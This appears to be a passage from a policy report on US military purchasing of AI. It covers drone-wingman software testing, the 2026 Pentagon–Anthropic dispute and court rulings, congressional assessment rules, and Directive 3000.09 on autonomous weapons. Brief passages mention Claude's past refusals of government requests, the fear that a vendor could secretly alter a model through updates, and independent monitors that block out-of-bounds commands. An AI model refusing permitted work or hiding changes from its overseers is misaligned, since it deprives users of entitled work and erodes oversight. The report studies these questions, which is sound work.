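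The competition for the primary contract has a related weakness, because the Air Force will judge the three vendors partly on operators' feedback, and operators may prefer whichever program they learned first. The service could vary the order in which crews try the three programs and count how often pilots wrongly predict what the software will do, as well as asking their opinions. Since the feedback affects the licence fee, vendors would then have a financial reason to make their software easy to predict.

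### The case for openness

Supporters of modular buying can reply that these risks exist in closed systems too, where the government has fewer ways to find and fix them. A single company can also issue a bad update or break the link between its own autopilot and mission software, and the buyer may then have to rely on that company's tests, explanation and repair timetable.

An open interface gives government testers a common place to attach their equipment. They can run all three vendors' software through the same scenarios, feed each one false sensor data and compare the results. A briefing by the Aerospace Corporation (2026), a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, lists permanent test environments and accredited processes for certifying new modules quickly. It also proposes judging success by whether qualified vendors can develop, test and integrate replacements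 independently throughout a system's life. With a permanent test environment, testers could check many of the 72 combinations cheaply by simulation and reserve flights for those that look suspicious.

Once the drone is in service, the government could record the pilot's order, the mission software's commands and the autopilot's response as they cross the interface. Investigators could then see which component went wrong without waiting for a vendor to release its logs. An independent company could also supply a monitor that blocks any command outside agreed limits, such as a turn towards a crewed aircraft. The monitor would need testing as well, but its job is much simpler than the AI pilot's, and it could stay the same while the AI pilots change.

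Keeping components separate also lets some assurance evidence accumulate. An autopilot used with three vendors' mission software builds up a flight record with all three. A-GRA also allows companies to update the AI pilot without altering the aircraft's safety-critical flight software. If engineers had to revise both together, each release would raise new doubts about the aircraft's basic ability to fly.

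The benefits of modular buying depend on rights, skills and money that the government may not have. The government needs the interface documents and the legal right to use them, so the statutory condition on intellectual property matters. Recording a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't explain why it produced a particular output, so testers may identify a faulty component and still not know when the fault will recur. Programme officials told GAO that published interfaces could help an adversary find cyber weaknesses. Independent testing also requires independent staff, and the Pentagon's test offices are shrinking.

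The strongest safety argument for modular buying is that the Air Force can replace one vendor's software with another's, but this works only if the replacement is ready. If the Air Force withdrew its primary software after an accident, and testers hadn't recently checked another vendor's program on the same aircraft and with the same crewed fighters, commanders would have to either ground the drones or fly an untested combination. On the illustrative count, keeping one reserve ready means testing 24 extra combinations a year. The six-year pool lets the Air Force license a reserve at any time, but a licence alone doesn't pay for those tests.

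## Who sets the limits when the military buys commercial AI?

When the Pentagon pays a contractor to write software to order, it decides what the software is for. A commercial AI model, by contrast, is trained for the general market and usually comes with a policy listing what customers may not do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after they failed to agree on two lines of such a policy.

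### Why the Pentagon buys ready-made models

In March and April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy commercially available products and services as far as practicable. Officials then changed the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, so that agencies generally have to buy commercial products when they can, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The same preference appears in the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction to look for existing software first.

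Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024 and produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models. Buying a ready-made model lets the department benefit from that spending and saves time. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no longer buying innovation.

The type of contract affects what the buyer can ask for. A firm-fixed-price licence suits a finished product with a known use, such as the face-matching software that the Department of Homeland Security uses at airports. An order under an existing government-wide contract is quicker, but the agency mostly has to accept terms that others negotiated. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract for a planning tool to meet deadlines, and then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

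Other transactions, the flexible agreements the Pentagon now uses by default for software, leave much more open to negotiation than ordinary contracts do. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, including Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million. GAO has found that other transactions carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency compared with ordinary contracts.

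The drawback of a ready-made model is that the buyer knows less about it. The buyer usually can't inspect the training data, so a tester can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or questions the model has seen before. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to run independent tests on data the vendor can't reach, which helps if the agency has such data. Developers also keep changing commercial products, sometimes without a government request. One agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance also got a chatbot the vendor had added.

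Buyers can negotiate for more control. Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, after delivering it to the department or a contractor, according to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The department therefore decides when the model changes, but it can learn what has changed only from its own tests and what the supplier tells it.

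### What went wrong in 13 purchases

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were military: an Air Force chatbot, an Army programme for AI infrastructure and testing, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, and Maven, which analyses imagery to find potential targets for people to assess. Officials at the four agencies and the Department of Commerce described the same six difficulties. They had too few technical experts, struggled to secure rights over data, and found that the usual procedures couldn't keep up with the technology. They also had trouble writing requirements, testing the systems and predicting their cost. GAO picked the cases for variety, so they don't show how common each problem is.

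Maven is the clearest case of loose wording causing trouble later. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get the capability quickly. Officials then found they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts didn't define them clearly enough. They are now adding performance measures before they award the next contracts. Maven's managers also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to a large purchase, an approach other programmes could copy.

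The XM-30 shows how price can limit the military's use of commercial AI. Vendors proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of about 1,700 vehicles. The Army refused and is seeking a cheaper arrangement. Even at a fifth of that price, a programme office would pay $100 million a year before testing anything with a crew.

Officials also struggled to decide how to test AI. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests don't exist yet. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether a new version justifies its higher price. The results are close to the recorded baseline a military team would need, but they measure the model without its operator.

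None of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 and recorded no lessons, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose. FEMA staff knew that their damage-assessment model confused types of dwelling and expected it to do worse in unfamiliar regions. They told the vendor, kept no record for colleagues, and renewed the contract for a year.

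GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require such records and share them, including contract clauses that worked, and all four agreed. For the Pentagon, sharing these records matters most where errors are hard to see. If a unit discovers that its operators have stopped questioning a model, for example, the next buyer couldn't learn that from the vendor's documents.

### Three orders from January 2026

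Hegseth's January memorandum made the 30-day deadline for deploying new commercial models "a primary procurement criterion" (Department of War). His reason was that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". This has some merit, since a unit that keeps an old model also keeps its known faults.

Those 30 days begin when the company releases the model to the public, so they have to cover security checks and installation as well as the team evaluation. Some of the tests an operator needs would fit. The times below are rough estimates.

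| What the trial would show | Time needed | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether operators accept more wrong advice than before | About two weeks | Yes, if scenarios and operators are ready |
| Whether the model warns of difficult conditions that testers already know about | A few days | Yes |
| Whether operators stop checking after weeks of good advice | Two to three months | No |
| Whether operators can still do the task without the model | Six months or more | No |

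The department could run the first two trials on every release. The other two measure how people change over time, so their results would always apply to an earlier model.

Frequent replacement also takes up operators' attention. If a supplier releases a model every three months, the department installs each one, and operators need four weeks to learn how it behaves, they spend nearly a third of their time working with a model they don't yet know.

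Hegseth left the delivery schedule to the AI office, which could send each new model to office staff first and keep the old one in battle management until the short trials finish. But he wrote that he wanted rapid updates "across all echelons", so the office might struggle to defend a delay. If department policy alone required the trials, his Barrier Removal Board could waive them.

The second order called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" by 9 April, as another primary criterion. Hegseth objected to ideological "tuning" that stops a model from giving truthful answers. A test of truthfulness would be useful to any operator. But developers tune all commercial models, partly to make them follow instructions and express uncertainty, so the office has to separate tuning that distorts answers from tuning that makes a model usable. Suppose two models are given a blurred image of a convoy, and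 one answers "military" while the other answers "probably military, but the image is poor". A benchmark that rewards directness would favour the first model even if it was wrong more often. A better benchmark would check whether the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Hegseth's third order gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier's usage policy no longer restricts the military, and only the law does. The Pentagon's rule on human judgement in the use of weapons is a department policy, which its own leaders can waive. The clause would apparently still allow a use that broke this policy but no law.

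### Two lines in a usage policy

Anthropic gave its military customers looser terms than the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the department didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in place.

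The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that the model might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

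Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

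The government then acted on several fronts:

- On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
- The same day Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.
- In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.
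- On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

Hegseth wanted modular buying to let the military replace components at commercial speed, yet he allowed half a year to phase out a single supplier's model. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted article and so a weak source.

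Other laboratories reached agreements with the department. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press in March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor's contract during a dispute, so his memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. Hegseth was on the other side of that dispute, so his remark that other vendors had raised no concerns needs the same caution.

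### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately because Congress assigns them to different courts. Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, ruled on one in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
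|---|---|---|
| Law used | A 2010 defence provision (10 U.S.C. § 3252), aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Could Anthropic tamper with Claude? | It can't reach a model once the military has installed it | It trains the model and could in theory send updates, which is enough |
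| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, and this was unlawful retaliation | No, it reacted to failed contract talks |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government |

The right-hand column follows Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account that is critical of the ruling.

The government's written case was a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during operations, wanted an approval role in military decisions, and had become hostile in the press. By August the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day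 after Hegseth signed the designation, to say "we are very close here".

The appeals judges gave much more weight to what nobody can check about the model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If testers can't fully inspect a model, the buyer has to rely partly on trust in its maker, which is harder when the two are in open conflict. This is the best argument for the ruling. Amodei cited the same weakness when he refused to allow Claude in lethal autonomous warfare, because he didn't think anyone could predict its behaviour well enough.

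The argument also applies to every other AI company, since they all train their own models and could in theory hide something in an update. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had told the government's lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court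 has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided by the end of November. Until it does, the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of defence work, even though the company won in California. Michael said on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk.

### Who should decide?

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon a secretary of defense, but neither has that power over a company's chief executive. Companies' policies also differ and change, so a commander using models from four suppliers could face four sets of rules in one operation.

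Michael also has a practical complaint. He declared that Anthropic's leaders said in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, that would be a bad arrangement for a unit under attack. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, so whoever answered the call would know less than the officer calling. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

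In November Michael complained more broadly that suppliers to the military can't use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. The restrictions he described go further than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant contractors who buy Claude on ordinary commercial terms.

One argument for supplier limits is that a developer has seen its model fail in ways the buyer hasn't, and a written restriction is one way to pass on that knowledge. Supplier limits may also matter more where public rules are weak. The department can waive its own weapons policy, and Congress has given it until 2027 to produce a standard way of assessing AI models.

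A usage policy is a weak check on the military, though. Lin described Anthropic's as a "purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also can't see how the department uses the model, so a breach would become known only if someone in government disclosed it. The policy therefore depends largely on officials choosing to honor their contracts.

Amodei's two limits need different answers. The limit on weapons is mainly a claim about reliability, so the department could test it. A contract could bar Claude from lethal autonomous warfare until the department's own trials showed an error rate below an agreed figure, and require Anthropic to disclose what it knows about the model's failures. The government would still decide, using the supplier's evidence. The limit on surveillance is mostly about what a government may do to its own citizens, and Congress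 is a better place to settle that than a software licence. If Congress does nothing, removing the licence term would leave only existing law, which Amodei thinks has not kept up with AI.

Neither argument required the government to blacklist anyone. In the California case, both sides accepted that the department may choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The appeals court changed the consequences of refusing the department's terms. In its request for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point about contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Lawyers at Herbert Smith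 Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk.

A supplier that knows its model is unreliable for some military task now has a reason not to say so. The appeals judges also cited past occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. One incident in the government's briefs involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Tying funding to use already penalises suppliers whose models decline tasks, and after this ruling their lawyers may want fewer refusals too.

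### What Congress has made law

Congress had already set some rules in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025. The section orders the Pentagon to form a team that will write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the team must match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering buying. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties because they are statutory.

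Congress set a slow schedule, giving the team until June 2027 to finish the framework and the department until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A supplier that released a model every three months would release about eight between Hegseth's memorandum and January 2028. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the department to adopt the most advanced models faster. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that anyone has coordinated the two efforts. They also point out that Congress set no minimum standard of performance, which spares the department from outdated thresholds but means a model could complete the assessment without having to reach any particular score.

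The definition of a major system leaves another gap because it excludes systems with fewer than 500 users in the department each year and those used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil would easily qualify, but a targeting aid used by 300 analysts would not, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues think the exclusions may cover some of the department's most powerful systems, and it is unclear whether the framework will apply to those systems in any form.

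Section 1513 of the act also requires security standards for contractors that develop or host AI, to protect against threats such as tampering with training data. The department must weigh these standards against the effects of slowing development. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for much more capable AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027.

For fiscal 2027, the House and Senate committees drafted provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, on competition in AI buying, and on using AI agents at scale. Congress was still negotiating the final act in early December, so none of these was law. Incident reporting would help operators most directly. If a model gave a unit bad advice, the unit would have to report it, and the next buyer might hear about it. At present, whether buyers learn of such problems depends on the Pentagon's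 promise to GAO to collect lessons from its AI purchases.

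## Which weapons are reviewed for human judgement over force?

An AI system that goes into a weapon also comes under the Pentagon's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, whatever terms its supplier accepts. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have claimed it bans them. When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

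The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets design rules for every weapon it covers and requires senior officials to approve a smaller group of those weapons. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which weapons need that approval.

### How much judgement is "appropriate"?

The directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. So a commander confident that only enemy aircraft are flying in an area could perhaps send a weapon there for 20 minutes and meet the standard without seeing any target.

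There is a good reason for this flexibility. If 20 missiles approached a ship over one minute, a sailor who had to approve each interception would have three seconds for each, so requiring individual approval would come close to banning the defence. But a reviewer can hardly fail a design for allowing too little judgement when nobody has said how much is enough. Teaming requirements that set no minimum standard have the same weakness.

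The rules on interfaces and limits are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the system performs, get feedback on the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Testers can check this by driving a target out of the permitted area and watching whether the weapon follows.

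Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon system. A drone wingman that carries only sensors is therefore outside the directive until the Air Force arms it.

### Who selects the target?

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends mainly on the wording of two definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

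These definitions overlap because the department defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what it intends them to do. A drone that can pick its own targets, but whose users have orders never to let it, fits both definitions. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

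On its own, a semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator must decide which targets to attack, but the definition doesn't require the operator to have seen the alternatives. A weapon whose software has filtered out better candidates could therefore still count as semi-autonomous.

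### Who approves what, and when

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

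At the development stage, these officials verify that the design allows human judgement, keeps attacks within set limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check that realistic tests have assessed its performance and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The interface, training and doctrine must also "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the closest the directive comes to a test of the human-machine team, though it sets no score for the team to reach.

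Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act as autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or installations with people in them, by attacking equipment during a sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment;
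- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition approval, testing and legal review.

Any of the four officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The rules on design, testing and legal review still apply under a waiver, but a weapon could go into service without any senior official having verified that it met them. The deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg, also supervises the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, so he could have to decide whether to waive the review for a drone that his subordinate wants to field.

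### Three weapons under the rules

If a pilot chooses an aircraft and fires a missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous and does not require senior review, even though it steers itself for the whole flight.

The classification is less secure when a missile starts looking for its target only after launch. The directive still treats the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that its seeker will find only the chosen target. As an invented example, suppose a crew fires at a ship ten minutes' flight away that can move at 15 metres a second. When the seeker switches on, the ship could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 254 square kilometres. If there is one other ship per 100 square kilometres on average, two or three will probably be in that area. If the crew sends the missile a new position two minutes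 before the seeker switches on, the area shrinks to about 10 square kilometres, with about a one in ten chance of containing another ship. The crew's procedure can therefore matter as much as the missile's design.

The second weapon is a ship's defence system, such as Aegis in its most automatic setting, that selects and shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches. It is autonomous under the directive because it selects the targets, but it is exempt from senior review because a crew supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack. The exemption would no longer apply if the navy let the system choose and strike launchers on shore.

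The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, which in ordinary military usage means equipment. That apparently includes equipment with people inside, such as a crewed aircraft. The exemption also rests on the assumption that supervision works, but in 2003 Patriot crews approved attacks on aircraft that their system had misidentified.

The same exemption probably covers many automatic counter-drone weapons at military bases, so the safety and legal reviews remain important checks. Hegseth shortened both in September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This rule prevents needless repeat reviews, but it relies on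 someone recognizing when a change is material.

The third is a drone wingman whose pilot tells it to attack any aircraft of a given type in a given area and period, leaving the drone to choose the individual aircraft. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but it explicitly excludes general classes and specific types of target. The drone is therefore autonomous. The directive doesn't forbid it, but requires both senior approvals because the drone is attacking rather than defending.

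Small changes to the instruction change the result, as the table shows.

| What the pilot tells the drone to do | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot down missiles coming at the pilot's own aircraft, with the pilot able to stop it | Operator-supervised | No, since it defends a crewed aircraft |
| Attack any aircraft of one type in an area, with the pilot able to stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
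| Attack any aircraft of one type in an area, with no radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jam any radar of one type in an area | Autonomous | No, since jamming is non-lethal and non-kinetic |

Whether a weapon needs a review depends on every use the department intends for it, so a drone meant to carry out all five instructions would need one.

Weapons like this have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone appeared. The Harpy searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because its operator chooses a type of target rather than a particular radar.

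Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up to seek cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres from where the scouts saw it. If the drones hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, the commander's original choice covers less and less of what they do. The directive leaves open when that choice no longer covers the drones' actions.

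### What the line does to buying

A programme that counts as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval, each involving three senior officials. Programme offices therefore have a reason to describe their systems as semi-autonomous teammates, and companies have a reason to sell them that way. The description may be accurate, and the incentive could even improve safety, because the easiest way to qualify is to leave target selection to a person.

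However, calling a weapon semi-autonomous doesn't settle its status. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that department guidance requires programmes to document why they are exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor would learn much more from this document than from a brochure, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish it. A service that is unsure of a weapon's status can ask a working group of officials for advice but doesn't have to.

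The Air Force calls its drone wingmen semi-autonomous, which could mean that officials recorded an exemption from review, but they could equally have conducted an unannounced review of an autonomous mode planned for later. Such descriptions are also inconclusive abroad. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a UN report that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya. The manufacturer disputes this.

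A software update can also make a weapon autonomous. Suppose a vendor updates a drone wingman's mission software so that when the drone loses sight of its target, it attacks the nearest aircraft of the same type. The drone now selects a target that no operator chose, so it has become an autonomous weapon, even though its airframe and missile are unchanged and its interface still complies with the Air Force's standard. The vendor may regard the update as a minor feature that avoids wasting a missile.

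Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous needs the senior review, unless one of the exemptions for defensive or non-lethal weapons applies. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Field commanders need specific approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemption.

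But the rules depend on someone recognising the change, and "substantially" is a matter of judgement. When several companies each update their software a few times a year, the programme office might see only a line in the release notes. A contract could require the vendor to declare, for every release, whether any function can attack something the operator didn't select. Testers could check each declaration by removing the chosen target halfway through a simulated attack and watching what the drone does.

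Buying commercial products affects when the review happens. The directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. The wording suggests that a weapon a company has already developed with its own money might need only the approval before fielding. Senior officials would then first see the design when it was finished and expensive to change.

The directive does not cover early research, as Horowitz told reporters in 2023. Formal development starts after the preliminary design review for most programmes, and later for some large ones. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but using a prototype in real operations does. The Pentagon has promised fast follow-on contracts to companies that win its swarm contest, so officials will need to decide early whether each winner's software selects targets.

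### How often have officials used the review?

There appears to be no public count of the weapons that officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted under a waiver. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Congressional Research Service says that senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing autonomous lethal weapons.

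Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and it knows of no reports to the contrary. But it notes that the department has never directly said so. It says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually cross the threshold.

Even a count of reviewed weapons would be hard to interpret by itself. If officials had reviewed only two in ten years, the services might have proposed very few autonomous weapons, or they might have classified most candidates as semi-autonomous. An outsider would also need to know how many exemptions programmes had claimed, and on what grounds.

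### The rewrite ordered in June

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The update was meant to keep pace with AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also had to follow the memorandum's general policy of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and testing rigorously.

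In the memorandum, Trump asked for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but didn't use the phrase "human judgment". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is useful in a weapon, but correction can come after the weapon has attacked the wrong target, whereas judgement over the use of force has to come before. A revised directive that relied on controllability alone would therefore be weaker than the 2023 text. Trump didn't order that change, and the memorandum would be compatible with either a stricter or a looser directive.

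Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later to object to the speed of the rewrite. He argued that weaker safeguards would raise the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by withdrawing American access to bases and airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had dedicated staff working on civilian harm, and wanted answers by 26 June.

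The argument about deliberate trickery is the strongest part of Gallego's letter, because it gives even a commander who cares only about military advantage a reason to test against a clever opponent. The 2023 directive already requires such tests. Gallego was concerned that 90 days left too little time to work out the effects of removing or shortening any of them.

Other critics think the definitions need work. Just Security recommends that the department keep its categories but clarify "specific target group" with harder examples, such as the scattered tanks. It also asks how the categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack.

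*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, goes further. They would count as an autonomous weapon any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention" by an operator, including software that commands other weapons. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that assigns drones to targets. They cite Ukraine, which uses about 400 types of drone and where a single small-drone strike typically involves three to six people. A force that wants to launch thousands of drones at once will want software to do most of that work.

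Bondar and Mande are right that looking only at munitions could miss where the choice is made. But the directive's 2023 text already defines an autonomous weapon by its function, so a service could classify command software as part of a weapon system without waiting for a rewrite. Their broader version would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might include route planners and intelligence summaries. If every significant update to these needed three senior signatures, the officials would probably start approving them without reading much. It would be more practical to include only software that assigns weapons to targets.

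The same paper shows that the terms for autonomy are unsettled. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security describes the V2U as reportedly able to carry out the whole sequence from search to strike without an operator.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The deadlines that Vincent reported from the Pentagon's 30 November memo on its new Autonomous Warfare Command did not include one for the directive. The department may be late, or it may have finished a version that it hasn't released. Congress should be able to tell which, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change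 and explain the reasons.

The 2023 revision is a poor guide to what will change. When the department replaced the 2012 version that year, its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), stated that the core remained the same. Horowitz described the changes as relatively minor and attributed the timing to a rule that directives need renewal every ten years. This time the president has ordered the change to speed up adoption.

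An eventual comparison of the two texts should cover more than the sentence on human judgement. If the department allowed a "specific target group" to include every aircraft of one type within a marked area, the wingman in the third case would become semi-autonomous and no longer need senior approval, yet the directive could keep its promise of appropriate human judgement word for word.

### What Congress has added

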